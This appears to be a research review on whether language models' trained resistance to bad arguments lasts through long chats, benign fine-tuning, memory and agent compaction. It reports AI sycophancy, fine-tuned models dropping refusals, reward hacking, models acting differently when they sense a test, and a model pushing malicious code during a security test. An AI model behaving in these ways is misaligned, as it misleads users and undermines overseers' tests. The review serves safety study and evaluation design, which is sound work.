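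Reminders have other drawbacks. Zhu and Yuan found that placing the current rule in front of the request recovered 62 percent of the lost compliance but used 13 percent more text. When the user had changed the rule and the reminder still contained the old one, models followed the old rule in 74 percent of cases. Updating the reminder reduced that to zero. An outdated inoculation could do similar harm if it led a model to keep rejecting a claim after good evidence for the claim had appeared.

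Dongre and colleagues restated the user's goal at the fourth and seventh turns of simulated customer-service conversations. The tested models' average divergence from GPT-4.1 fell by only 6 to 12 percent, but another model's ratings of how well the replies fitted the goal rose from about 2.8 to 3.4 out of 5. They describe the reduction in drift as consistent, but in the rewriting task, their estimate of the level at which Llama 3.1 70B's divergence settles rose from 14.8 to 15.7 with reminders.

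Stronger instructions can also make a model less kind. Pulipaka and colleagues found that models that yielded to users under ordinary instructions became cold and dismissive when told to put accuracy first. A user who has just been publicly humiliated over a false belief needs to learn the correct fact without a lecture that ignores how she feels.

The reminder experiments by Leins, Zhu, Dongre and their colleagues make it likely that repeating an inoculation during a conversation would help a model for a reply or two. But they did not involve a user who keeps arguing for a false claim, so they do not show how well the inoculation would hold against a persuader who adapts, especially if the model gives in when its reasoning already contains the correct answer.

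### What companies say about long chats

In August 2025, after a lawsuit over a teenager's suicide, OpenAI acknowledged that "parts of the model's safety training may degrade" as a conversation grows. For example, it said, ChatGPT might correctly point to a suicide hotline at first but give an answer that breaches its safeguards after many messages (quoted in Ars Technica, *After teen suicide, OpenAI claims it is “helping people when they need it most”*).

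OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes updates for noticing risk that emerges gradually. Quantum Zeitgeist's *OpenAI Improves ChatGPT to Recognize Harmful Intent Over Time* reports that safe responses improved by 52 percent in cases of potential harm to others and by 39 percent in cases of suicide and self-harm. These figures concern recognizing danger, a different skill from resisting a bad argument. In July 2026, OpenAI reported that a model built to work alone for very long periods had behaved in unwanted ways that pre-deployment tests had missed.

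Anthropic appears to use reminders in long conversations. Anthropic's *System Prompts* describes how the company's apps give Claude instructions at the start of every conversation. Codependent AI's blog post *the truth about long conversation reminders* quotes what it presents as a leaked version of these instructions. According to the quoted text, Anthropic adds a "long_conversation_reminder" to the end of a user's message "to help Claude remember its instructions over long conversations". Leins and colleagues delivered their reminders similarly, as user messages marked "System:".

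### Starting again with a fresh context

Starting a new conversation removes all the accumulated pressure, but the user also loses everything useful in the old conversation, including any inoculation that existed only there.

Starting a new chat is also less of a fresh start when the software saves notes about the user, because a claim the user made earlier can still influence later answers. *Agents Don't Just Agree, They Remember* (2026) tested personal assistants that keep such notes. On later tasks in a different subject area, the failure rate was 43.4 percent if the assistant had saved the user's claim and 17.8 percent if the claim had stayed in the first chat.

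Saved notes can also preserve a model's resistance. *Recalling Too Well* (2026) compared assistants that had earlier supported a user's mistaken view with assistants that had pushed back. With a memory system called Zep, the later sycophancy rate on moral questions was 24.8 percent after support and 15.7 percent after pushback. On science questions, the rates were 8.5 and 3.6 percent. Zep seems to have saved the assistant's objection as well as the user's claim. With every memory system tested, sycophancy fell further when the user had admitted the mistake.

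## 2023 to 2026: what later fine-tuning does to trained resistance

A new conversation gives a model a fresh context but doesn't change its weights. Fine-tuning does, and companies often fine-tune a model that someone else built, for example on their own customer-service records. Cao, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*, showed that such training can change unrelated behaviour. Llama 3.1 8B at first refused to explain how to rob a bank. After the researchers fine-tuned it on 1,600 ordinary instructions and answers, it began to set out a plan. After the same amount of training on school maths problems, it still refused.

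Nobody appears to have published an experiment in which a model is trained to resist fallacious arguments, fine-tuned on something harmless and then tested again. The evidence comes instead from studies of refusals, factual recall, general skills and models' reactions to "Are you sure?". Researchers have followed refusals through later training in detail, but refusing a harmful request is different from resisting a bad argument.

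### How harmless training can disturb an earlier behaviour

Fine-tuning adjusts a model's weights in small steps, each of which makes the new training answers a little more likely. Different skills share some of these weights, so improving one skill can disturb another. For example, some of the weights that help a model write a customer-service reply also affect whether it accepts a user's claim. Fine-tuning doesn't correct the disturbance because it scores only the new examples.

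Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026), in *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic*, worked out one form of this disturbance in a very small model that stores facts. Part of each fact's internal representation is its own, and part is common to all the facts, for instance because every question about a home town has the same wording. The strength of the common part is α, which runs from 0 to 1. When the model trains only on new facts, all the old ones move in nearly the same way:

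movement of an old fact ≈ −α × average error gradient of the new facts

The gradient is the direction in which the error on the new facts rises fastest, and the minus sign means training moves the opposite way. If the old and new facts have nothing in common, α is 0 and the old ones stay unchanged. Learning the new facts changes all the old ones when the two sets have a lot in common.

Another explanation is that the model learned the earlier behaviour only shallowly. Developers teach a model to be safe or truthful late in its training and on relatively little data, after pretraining, in which it learns from an enormous body of text. Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Resist Alignment*, argue that this makes the late lessons fragile. Their theory treats training as a form of data compression. It predicts that when further training disturbs a model, its fit to a small dataset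 changes much more than its fit to a large one:

size of dataset × change in fit ≈ the same for every dataset

Suppose a model learned its general habits from a million documents and its resistance to manipulation from a thousand. By this rule, later fine-tuning would shift the resistance a thousand times as much as the habits.

Ji and colleagues trained Llama 2 7B and Gemma 2B to write positive film reviews, using 1,000 to 10,000 examples, and then trained them on up to 2,000 negative reviews. The models trained on the largest number of positive reviews lost their positivity fastest at first and ended up less positive than the others. But the second round taught the opposite of the first, which ordinary customer-service records wouldn't do, so this is only indirect evidence about harmless fine-tuning.

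### Lost knowledge and knowledge that no longer shows

A model that stops giving correct answers after new training may have lost the relevant knowledge, or it may still have the knowledge but no longer use it. Zheng, Cai and colleagues (2025) used brief retraining to distinguish these cases in *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models*. They trained a model on facts about 100,000 invented people and on answering questions about them, then trained it on 20,000 new people. Within 150 steps of the new training, its accuracy on the old questions fell from nearly 100 percent to about 10 percent.

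The researchers next took copies of the model from different points in the new training, retrained each with one pass through half of the old questions, and tested it on the other half. Copies from the first 150 steps answered nearly all of them correctly, and a copy from the end of the new training still got 96 percent right. The retraining hadn't included those answers, so the model must have kept them. The new training had mostly disrupted how the model applied its knowledge to that kind of question.

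Ebbinghaus's relearning experiments relied on a similar idea. A model that resists manipulation again after a few examples may be drawing on its earlier training, or it may just learn quickly. Researchers could find out by giving the same examples to a model that never had the earlier training.

Palit and colleagues found that a model can recover some forgotten facts without retraining on them. In their main experiment, recall of the old facts collapsed, partly recovered while the model continued to train on new facts alone, and then slowly declined. The collapse happened because the old facts all moved together, keeping almost the same positions relative to one another. When the researchers subtracted this shared movement, the collapse disappeared, but the slow decline remained because it came from separate changes to each fact that had built up over time.

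In OLMo 2 1B, a pretrained language model, recall of the old facts recovered on its own only when the new facts were arbitrary, such as invented people with randomly chosen employers. When the new facts followed a pattern, recall of the old ones kept falling. In both cases, removing a single direction from each weight update restored most of the old facts. So a model can have hidden and eroded knowledge at the same time, and brief retraining should help more with the hidden part. Nobody has shown that a behaviour such as resistance fades in the same two ways as a fact.

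### Refusals before and after 138 rounds of fine-tuning

Cao and colleagues fine-tuned eight chat models on five harmless datasets, with repeated runs, producing 138 new versions. Three of the datasets contained general or coding instructions with answers, and the other two contained maths problems and medical exam questions. The table shows how often four of the models complied with harmful requests. The ranges cover different datasets and repeated runs.

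| Model | Before | After instruction data | After maths or medical data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.7% | 34–59% | 0.3–1.4% |
| Qwen3 8B | 3.1% | 23–34% | 1.4–3.8% |
| Ministral 8B | 24.3% | 46–92% | 22–28% |
| Qwen3 32B | 2.1% | 13–22% | 0.3–1.0% |

For these results, the researchers trained a small set of added weights. When they trained all of Llama's weights on the instruction data, Llama complied with 54 to 84 percent of the harmful requests. Instruction data may do more damage because it resembles what people ask a chatbot, and every example shows the model going straight to an answer. But maths data isn't always safe, since training another model, OLMo 2 13B, on maths problems raised its compliance by 23 to 35 points.

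Repeated runs with the same model and data differed by up to 26 points, depending only on the random seed. A developer who fine-tunes a model once and finds its refusals intact might therefore have seen them weaken with a different seed.

Cao and colleagues used a probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activity, to test whether the models had stopped recognising harm. They fitted it to each original model and applied it unchanged to the fine-tuned versions. The probe, applied at the end of the user's request, separated harmful from harmless requests as well in all 138 fine-tuned versions as it had in the originals, including one version that complied with 92 percent of the harmful requests.

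The change came later, just before the answer began. There, the gap between the harmfulness probe's scores for harmful and harmless requests, relative to the spread of the scores, shrank to a median of 38 percent of its original size in versions whose refusals had weakened, compared with 87 percent in versions that still refused. A probe for request length, which is unrelated to harmfulness, also got worse at that point, so some change there is normal. But only the harmfulness probe's results closely tracked how much each version refused.

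The model looks like it has kept the knowledge but no longer expresses it. This is similar to the models that conceded a point in long arguments while their reasoning still contained the correct answer. But a probe shows only that information is present, and the model may not be using it. *DataShield* (2026) reached the same conclusion by a different method, finding that fine-tuned models still distinguished harmful prompts but had become more compliant.

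In 2023, Xiangyu Qi and colleagues reported that fine-tuning a model on harmless data can weaken its safety training. According to *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026), as few as 100 harmless examples can severely damage that training.

### Giving in to "Are you sure?"

*Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* provides the closest evidence on resistance to pushback from users. It compared 13 model versions from five families at successive stages of training. After a model answered a multiple-choice question correctly, the researchers replied, "Are you sure? I don't think that's right."

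The three pretrained models testable this way mostly kept their answers, and almost always on the questions where they were most certain. Every version with further training gave up correct answers more often than the pretrained model it came from. Even on the 20 percent of questions where they were most certain, the finished chat models gave up 6 to 52 percent of their correct answers.

The training that turns a pretrained model into a chatbot can make the model easier to talk out of a correct answer. The stage responsible varied by model family. In the Tülu 3 family, the version produced by the first round of fine-tuning was the easiest to sway, and later training on people's preferences reduced the problem. In the OLMo 2 family, every stage made it worse.

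These results show that developers can reduce a model's resistance without intending to. However, the user gave no argument. The models had also never been trained to resist, so the results don't show such training wearing off.

### Why some training forgets less

In supervised fine-tuning, a model learns to imitate answers that someone else has written. In reinforcement learning, it produces its own answers and the training rewards the good ones. *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) compared the two on maths, chemistry and tool-use tasks with Qwen 2.5 3B. Both methods improved the model's performance on the new task by similar amounts, but supervised fine-tuning greatly lowered its scores on older, unrelated tests, while reinforcement learning hardly changed them.

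They traced the difference to how far training moves the model's answers from those it would have given before. They measured this distance on the new task with the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

KL = sum over answers of *p*(before) × ln(*p*(before) ÷ *p*(after))

Suppose a model originally gives one answer 90 percent of the time and another 10 percent. If training changes the split to 80 and 20, the KL divergence from the original model is about 0.04. At 50 and 50, it is about 0.37, ten times as much. This distance accounted for 96 percent of the variation in forgetting in a small test network and 71 percent in the language models. Reinforcement learning tends to keep the distance small because it builds on answers the model already gives.

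In *Retaining by Doing*, Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025) also found less forgetting with reinforcement learning and attributed this to training on the model's own answers. *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting* (2026) found that reinforcement learning preserved more of the internal circuits of Qwen2.5 3B, although the model learned the new task more slowly.

Joshi, Srebro and Malach (2026), in *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain*, dispute that supervised fine-tuning is inherently so destructive. They point out that developers usually choose the training settings that score best on the new task. When they trained Qwen2.5 7B on a tool-use task, they also tried a gentler setting, with smaller batches of examples and a lower learning rate, which changes the weights less at each step. It scored only 1.03 points below the best setting on the new task but kept 9.27 points more on older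 abilities.

Their main experiments averaged scores across nine older abilities, including refusing harmful requests and withstanding jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards. After gentle supervised training on chemistry, the model gained 34.6 points on the new task and lost 1.4 points on the older abilities. The setting with the best chemistry score gained another 2.2 points on chemistry but lost another 7.1 on the older abilities.

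Training on the model's own answers still had an advantage in one case, American bar exam questions. One such method lost 5.4 points on older abilities, while the best compromise for supervised training lost 9.9. So the choice of method matters, but a developer who wants to keep an earlier behaviour should first try smaller steps.

Most of the losses were on tasks that required the model to write out an answer, while multiple-choice scores held up fairly well. A multiple-choice test could therefore miss a fall in resistance that would be obvious in conversation. Joshi and colleagues also tested whether how far the weights had moved could serve as an early warning, but it didn't distinguish the destructive settings from the gentle ones, so a developer has to test an old behaviour directly to know whether it has survived.

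### Training a model to resist bad arguments

Several teams have trained models to withstand users who are wrong. Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025), in *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, taught Gemini 2.5 Flash to respond the same way whether or not a prompt contained an irrelevant cue, such as the user's opinion. One method trained the model on its own responses, and another made its internal activity consistent. Both reduced sycophancy about equally, but the first worked better against jailbreaks.

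Consistency training helps only if the behavior it makes consistent is a good one. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) found that the methods it tested reliably reduced reward hacking, in which a model exploits flaws in a test instead of doing the task, but made sycophancy worse. A likely reason is that reward hacks differ from case to case, while agreeing with the user is a simple strategy that works everywhere. Consistency training can therefore make occasional sycophancy regular. Irpan and colleagues' approach guards against this by teaching the model to ignore the user's cue.

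The closest match to technique-based inoculation is a training format in *Vulnerability of LLMs' Stated Beliefs?* (2026). As a forewarning, each example first instructs the model to keep to correct answers despite persuasive arguments or social pressure. A question follows, with an argument for a wrong answer. The model's reply gives the correct answer, names the persuasion tactic, explains that the tactic is not evidence, and repeats the answer.

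Because the argument in this format is always wrong and the model always keeps its answer, a model could learn to reject every argument. *Teaching Models to Balance Resisting and Accepting Persuasion* (2024) tested this by training some models only to resist. They became better at rejecting wrong arguments but lost the ability to accept correct ones. Training models to do both gave the best overall accuracy.

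Resisting pressure and accepting evidence are hard to balance because the two abilities seem to depend on some of the same components. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) identified weights that contribute to sycophancy and removed them. The models became less sycophantic and still did well at reading comprehension, factual recall and coding, but they also responded less to credible sources. *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (2026) also found overlapping components, and a frequent trade-off between the two abilities even when training aimed at both.

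The trade-off affects how to interpret any later loss of resistance. If fine-tuning makes a stubborn model easier to persuade, the model may now accept more bad arguments, more good ones or both, but only accepting more bad arguments is a loss of protection.

*Sycophancy under Pressure* (2025) reports that a method called Pressure-Tune made models of several families and sizes more resistant to misleading users on science questions. Their accuracy without pressure stayed about the same, apart from a slight drop in Llama 3.1 8B. This shows that the training worked, but customers would usually receive the model after further changes or change it themselves.

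Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues (2025), in *Open Character Training*, come closer to testing whether a trained trait is more than superficial. They gave three small models 11 characters, including a sarcastic one and a candid one that tells people hard truths. The models first imitated a stronger model playing each character, then trained on text they had written themselves, in which they described their own character or talked with a copy of themselves.

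The researchers then put a reply from the original, untrained model into the conversation, asked the trained model to continue, and tested whether a classifier could recognise the character in the continuation. The classifier scored between 0.66 and 0.84, where 1 is perfect, for models trained only to imitate, and between 0.86 and 0.95 for models also trained on their own text. The second stage clearly helped the characters survive a misleading context. Maiya and colleagues didn't fine-tune the finished models on anything else, so a character that holds up well in conversation might still fade after 1,600 examples of ordinary instructions.

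### Mixing in old examples, retraining and starting earlier

The simplest protection is replay, which means mixing some of the old training examples into the new ones. In Zheng and colleagues' experiment with invented people, accuracy on the old questions after the new training was 11 percent without replay, 77 percent with a fifth of the old data, and 81 percent with half. Of the methods they tried that used no old data, freezing the model's lower layers, which process the text first, worked best, with 44 percent accuracy.

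Replay may work better when the model writes the answers itself. *On-Policy Replay for Continual Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) trained Qwen2.5 7B on a series of tasks and measured how much its scores on earlier tasks changed by the end. The forgetting score was −13.93 without replay and improved to −2.29 with 1 percent replay and −0.65 with 10 percent. Across three models, replaying the model's own answers led to 42 to 46 percent less forgetting than ordinary replay.

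This resembles the testing effect in people, but the cause is probably different. A model's own answers are close to what it already tends to write, so training on them changes the model less.

Replay has also helped preserve safety training. In *GR-SAP* (2026), models generated their own safety examples, and making these a tenth of the new training data was enough to preserve their safety behaviour. The researchers included many difficult cases because a random sample would have been mostly easy ones. Replay for resistance to manipulation might also need many difficult examples, since a model learns little about subtle fallacies from crude ones.

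*Preserving Safety During Sequential Fine-Tuning* (2026) notes that replaying too many safety examples can make a model refuse harmless requests. The equivalent for trained resistance would be a model that rejects valid corrections. In the same study, Mistral and Llama models were fine-tuned on coding, German summaries and science questions in all six possible orders. Without replay, both models ended up easier to attack than at the start, by an amount that depended largely on which task came last. Testing a model after the first task would therefore be a poor way to predict how the finished model behaves.

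Brief retraining afterwards is more like a booster. Zheng and colleagues' 96 percent recovery suggests it can restore a great deal if the model has kept the underlying knowledge. They measured recovery straight after the retraining, so the figure doesn't show how well the restored skill would survive training on another task. A developer also has to notice the loss before retraining, whereas replay works during the new training.

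Developers could instead teach the behaviour earlier, hoping it becomes part of the model's general habits. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) added text about well-behaved AI systems to pretraining. After the usual later training, models gave misaligned answers 13.2 percent of the time if the text had been included throughout pretraining, and 15.2 percent of the time if it had been included only in the last 1 percent of pretraining. Starting early may help slightly, but adding the text near the end seems to give most of the benefit. This counts somewhat against the idea that a behaviour must be taught early to last, although the later training was a single standard course and not a series of new tasks.

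### Inoculation prompting

Inoculation prompting is a technique for training language models that works differently from psychological inoculation. Developers use it when training data teach something useful along with something unwanted. For example, a model trained on code with security flaws may start to behave badly even in conversations unrelated to code. The developer adds an instruction to the training examples that asks for the unwanted trait, then removes the instruction after training.

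One experiment in *Inoculation Prompting* (2025) trained a model on insecure code with the added instruction "You are a malicious, evil assistant". A model given that instruction would be expected to write insecure code, so the training put less pressure on the model to change how it behaves without the instruction. After training, the model showed no general bad behaviour when given an ordinary prompt or none.

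But the model had still learned the behaviour. The researchers could easily bring it out with the instruction "You are evil", and to some degree with "You write insecure code". *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) studied two behaviours in Qwen2.5 models. The behaviour returned more strongly when a prompt put the model in an internal state closer to its state during training. Similarity in internal state predicted the return better than similarity in wording, though this finding is only a correlation.

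Inoculation prompting is very different from psychological inoculation, as the climate petition shows. For psychological inoculation, a developer would show the model the petition, explain that many of the signatories aren't climate scientists and train it to say so. With inoculation prompting, the developer would train the model on replies that accept the petition's claim, under an instruction such as "You believe every petition you see". Without the instruction, the model might go back to answering sensibly, but it would not have learned what is wrong with the petition.

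Another difference is that psychological inoculation prepares someone for a later attack, while inoculation prompting limits what a model picks up from its own training data. Inoculation prompting can be useful for this, especially if developers apply it selectively. *Don't Inoculate Everything* (2026) compared adding the instruction to every training example with adding it only to examples that showed the unwanted trait. On average over six tasks, the selective version kept more of the wanted traits and less of the unwanted ones, though it could let more of the unwanted trait through in a task about poetic style.

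*Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) tested preparing the model earlier, between pretraining and fine-tuning, with an invented marker instead of an ordinary instruction. This worked less well than inoculation prompting when the model had to learn two tasks. Adding formatting instructions to the test questions also weakened its protection, but hardly affected models that had received inoculation prompting.

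Repeating a psychological inoculation lesson can restore a person's protection, but repeating the instruction from inoculation prompting brings back the behaviour the developer wanted to avoid.

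## Measuring durability in a model with the lessons of the human studies

A developer who has trained a model to resist bad arguments can measure how long the resistance lasts with much the same design psychologists developed for people. Suppose she fine-tunes a model on misleading petitions and sound replies to them. As a control, she also needs a second copy of the model with the same amount of training on something unrelated, just as the control group in the *Bad News* experiments played Tetris. She then measures the hold rate, the share of cases in which a model keeps a correct answer under unsound pressure.

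### Setting up the test

She starts a separate set of conversations for each length. The user brings up the climate petition in the first message in one set and in the twentieth in another, and she scores only the reply to it, just as each person in later inoculation studies took a single post-test. The first nineteen turns could be small talk, which tests whether length alone weakens resistance, or argument, which tests whether pressure weakens it. If the user argues for one claim throughout, the conversation has to continue after the model concedes. Otherwise, as in *SPINE*, only the firmest positions remain in the later turns.

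Some arguments should match the training examples and others should be new, because McGuire found that protection against the two kinds changes differently over time. A language model can write the new ones. In *Beyond Fixed Benchmarks and Worst-Case Attacks* (2026), the persuading model gets a false belief, one persuasion technique and its earlier messages, so that it doesn't repeat their phrasing. Because it doesn't adapt to the tested model's replies, both copies can face identical arguments. A determined user would adapt and be harder to resist, so the developer should also run the test with a persuader that adapts.

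She should count only questions that both copies really know the answer to. In *Conformity Mitigations in Large Language Models Lie on a Single Resistance–Receptivity Frontier*, Hussain and Nielbo (2026) told 23 models that other models disagreed with their correct answers. When four others agreed on a wrong answer to a general-knowledge question, models gave up 15 percent of the correct answers they had kept against a single dissenter and 73 percent of those they had not. Many of the answers in the second group were probably lucky guesses.

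Deciding which replies count as holding is also hard. *Pushback in a Haystack* (2026) tested how people's beliefs changed after they read replies of varying directness. Among English and German speakers, only an explicit refutation reliably corrected false beliefs. At least in those languages, a reply that praises the user's point and buries the correction in its fourth sentence shouldn't count as a clear hold.

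Finally, the developer gives both copies the same later fine-tuning and repeats the tests. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, 2026) describes a careful method for such before-and-after comparisons. The method starts by testing an unchanged model twice, because any difference between the two runs must be noise.

Kaplan's experiments also give a reason to test with reasoning both on and off. Kaplan fine-tuned Qwen3.5-9B on medical advice, some of it subtly harmful. When the model reasoned before answering, its behaviour looked the same as after training on correct advice alone, even when three-quarters of the advice was harmful. With reasoning off, its behaviour shifted steadily as the harmful share rose. Kaplan tested self-interest, acceptance of oversight and harmful requests, but not resistance to argument, which may behave differently.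 Still, customers often turn reasoning off to save money, and a test run only with reasoning on could miss a loss of resistance that those customers would encounter.

### Problems that disappear and problems that return

In some of the 2025 experiments on people, about half the participants never came back for the last test. Tests on a model have no such dropout, and the developer can reset the model by opening a new conversation. She can also copy a conversation at turn 5, ask a test question in the copy and continue the original without the question in it, a method Zhu and Yuan used.

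Without a copy, repeated testing is a problem again. If the model is asked at turn 5 whether a petition's signatories are qualified, the question and its answer stay in the context. They may act as a reminder at turn 20, much as rating posts may have kept the *Bad News* players in practice. But if the model conceded at turn 5, that answer could weaken its resistance later.

Time can also matter if the developer tests a model through a company's service. Providers sometimes update a model without changing its name, so a durability test needs a fixed version. Kaplan describes a study that tested ChatGPT-5 twice under the same name, two months apart, and found that the balance of harmful to helpful behaviour in long conversations had reversed.

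### Retention in an invented example

The developer calculates retention from the gap in hold rates:

retention = (trained − untrained, later) ÷ (trained − untrained, at first)

These numbers are invented:

| Test | Trained model holds | Untrained model holds | Gap | Retention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turn 1 | 90% | 60% | 30 points | |
| Turn 20 | 70% | 50% | 20 points | 67% |
| Turn 1, after the same fine-tuning of both | 75% | 60% | 15 points | 50% |

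Comparing the trained model with the untrained one shows that fine-tuning removed more protection than the long conversation did, even though the trained model fell 20 points over the conversation and only 15 after fine-tuning. The untrained model also lost 10 points by turn 20, so half of the trained model's fall in the conversation would have happened without the training. After fine-tuning, the untrained model still held in 60 percent of cases, so all 15 points the trained model lost were lost protection.

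Estimating retention takes a lot of data. With 200 independent conversations for each figure in the table, the 95 percent interval around a retention of 67 percent would run from about 31 to 103 percent. With 2,000, it would run from about 55 to 78 percent. Conversations cost less than human participants, but 2,000 conversations about the same ten questions aren't 2,000 independent tests, so Kaplan treats six paraphrases of a question as one item when calculating the error.

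### Accepting sound corrections

A model that never changed its answer would be useless to anyone who had caught it in a mistake, but it would do extremely well on this test. It would hold in 100 percent of cases at both lengths, so its lead over the untrained model would grow from 40 to 50 points, a retention of 125 percent.

The developer therefore needs a second measure, how often the model accepts a sound correction. If it says the climate petition has 13,000 signatures and the user pastes in the organisers' own figure of more than 31,000, it should change its answer. *Persuasion Dynamics in LLMs* (2025) tracks both abilities turn by turn, recording how many right answers bad persuasion overturns and how many wrong answers good persuasion puts right. Another invented example shows how the two measures work together:

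| Model | Gives in to unsound arguments | Accepts sound corrections | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 40% | 80% | 40 points |
| Trained | 10% | 70% | 60 points |
| Never changes its answer | 0% | 0% | 0 points |

The trained model is somewhat harder to persuade overall, but it is also better at telling good reasons from bad ones. An evaluation should report both columns at every conversation length and after fine-tuning, because a model could keep its hold rate over twenty turns by becoming less responsive to everything.

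Current models seem to trade one ability for the other. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* compared how often models adopted an answer suggested by the user with how often they adopted one from a source described as reliable, such as an expert or a textbook. Claude Opus 5 adopted the user's answer far less often than Claude Sonnet 5 did (21 percent of the time versus 78 percent), but it also adopted the reliable source's answer far less often (27 percent versus 98 percent).

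Hussain and Nielbo found the same pattern when they tried to make models firmer with instructions. The strongest published method they tested raised the share of correct answers that models kept against a wrong group by 7.9 percentage points, but lowered the share of correct answers they accepted from a group that was right by 15.3 points. All five methods that required an immediate answer had a similar tradeoff.

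Letting models reason first partly avoided the usual trade-off between resistance and acceptance. In general-knowledge subjects where models could work out the answer themselves, it improved resistance by 7.2 points and acceptance by 9.6, but the trade-off remained on difficult science questions and obscure facts. This makes it less promising for something like the petition, because nobody can work out by reasoning alone who signed it. Training on both good and bad persuasion may do better than instructions, but nobody has shown that the balance it produces survives later fine-tuning.

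### When the model recognises the test

The people in inoculation studies knew they were in a study, and models can often tell when they are being tested. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) asked 12 models whether transcripts came from tests or from real use. Given one transcript of each kind, the models would rank the test as more test-like between 76 and 89 percent of the time, depending on the model. Models may recognize tests less often when they aren't asked to.

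Newer models also bring up the possibility that they are being tested. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) describes recent findings by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models before release. In one pre-release test, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated in 96 percent of runs, according to *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网. A model that considers the question may not conclude that it is being tested, or act on that conclusion.

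Anthropic's system card for the model, the safety report published at its release, comes closer to measuring behaviour. In 43 percent of audit transcripts, the model's internal activity suggested that it treated the situation as a test and that this affected a real choice. For three earlier models the figure was 32 to 36 percent. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) objects that the card reports almost nothing about how the choices changed, or in which direction.

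Searching a model's replies for remarks about being tested won't solve the problem. In UK government testing, the earlier Claude Opus 4.6 correctly identified evaluations 80 percent of the time but said so in only 2.3 percent of interactions, according to IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness*.

Recognising a test can make a model behave better or worse. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared six models in OpenAI's safety tests and in similar real situations, and all six did worse in the tests. Telling a model only that it was being evaluated made no significant difference. Telling it what the evaluation measured changed its performance substantially, for the better if the description was right and for the worse if it was wrong. So a model that recognises a test of resistance to persuasion may resist more than usual, while one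 that mistakes it for a test of politeness may resist less.

A small experiment on Anthropic's Fable 5.2 had a different result. When peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, added one line saying the task was part of a benchmark measuring "agent behaviour", the share of attempts in which the model took an illegitimate shortcut fell from 34 to 7 percent. The rate for the previous version barely changed. The line hinted at what the benchmark measured, which may reconcile the two findings, but peralice calls the work very tentative.

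If recognising the test raised both copies' hold rates by the same amount at every conversation length, the gap between them would not change. There is little reason to expect this, because twenty messages from a user who never concedes anything look less like real life than one question does. Suppose that in the first invented example, the trained model holds in 70 percent of cases at turn 20 because it has recognised the test, but would hold in only 60 percent with a real user. If the other figures are accurate, the true gap is 10 points and retention is 33 percent, half the measured value. Recognition only at turn 1 would instead make protection seem to fade faster than it does.

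The developer can at least check whether recognition differs between the two copies and between lengths. She should ask about it in a separate copy of each conversation, after the scored reply, because the question suggests to the model that it is being tested. Li and colleagues acknowledge that their own questions may prime models this way.

Failures are easier to interpret than successes. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026), which followed Claude Mythos 5's attack on a real software project during a security test, recommends treating bad behaviour as important evidence even when a model reasons that its surroundings are simulated. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that newer models behaved better, and that the UK institute and Anthropic disagree about whether this was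 because they were better trained or because they recognised the test. A high hold rate in a test that a model could easily recognise would leave the same doubt.

### Agents that lose their notes

An agent (a model that works through long tasks with tools) often produces more text than its context can hold. The software around it then performs compaction, replacing the older text with a summary. If the inoculation was in that text, the agent can lose it. This is closer to human forgetting than anything in an ordinary chat.

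*The Compaction Cliff in Long-Running AI Agent Memory* (Zerhoudi, Mitrović and Granitzer, 2026) measured how many safety rules from 20 real agent configurations survived when Claude Sonnet 4.6 summarised them with the prompt used in Anthropic's coding tool. The summaries retained 53 percent of the rules after one round and 10 percent after five. A system that sorted the text first and kept the rules word for word preserved 96 percent over five rounds.

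An average hold rate can hide sudden losses. *Delivery, Not Storage* (2026) gave a coding agent ten facts once and tracked them through repeated compaction. Every summary contained either all ten or none. If an inoculation behaves the same way, each agent is fully prepared until a summary omits its text and unprepared afterwards, yet the average over many agents declines smoothly, like a forgetting curve. The developer should therefore also check whether the text is still present in each conversation.

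Notes saved between sessions can also become distorted. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) describes how software that merges notes can keep a claim but drop the limits its source placed on its use. This happened in 48 of 49 combinations of model and memory system. An inoculation seems especially vulnerable to this because it contains the false claim it refutes. A summary might keep "31,000 scientists signed a petition" but omit that the signatures included fake ones, such as those of Charles Darwin and the Spice Girls. The agent would then be worse off than one with no note, though nobody appears to have tested this with an inoculation.

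The developer can test whether missing text explains a fall in the hold rate by restoring the lesson's original wording and repeating the attack. If the hold rate recovers, the missing text explains the fall, and pasting it back in works as a booster. If it doesn't, the agent is giving way even with the lesson in its context, as models did in many of the long arguments.
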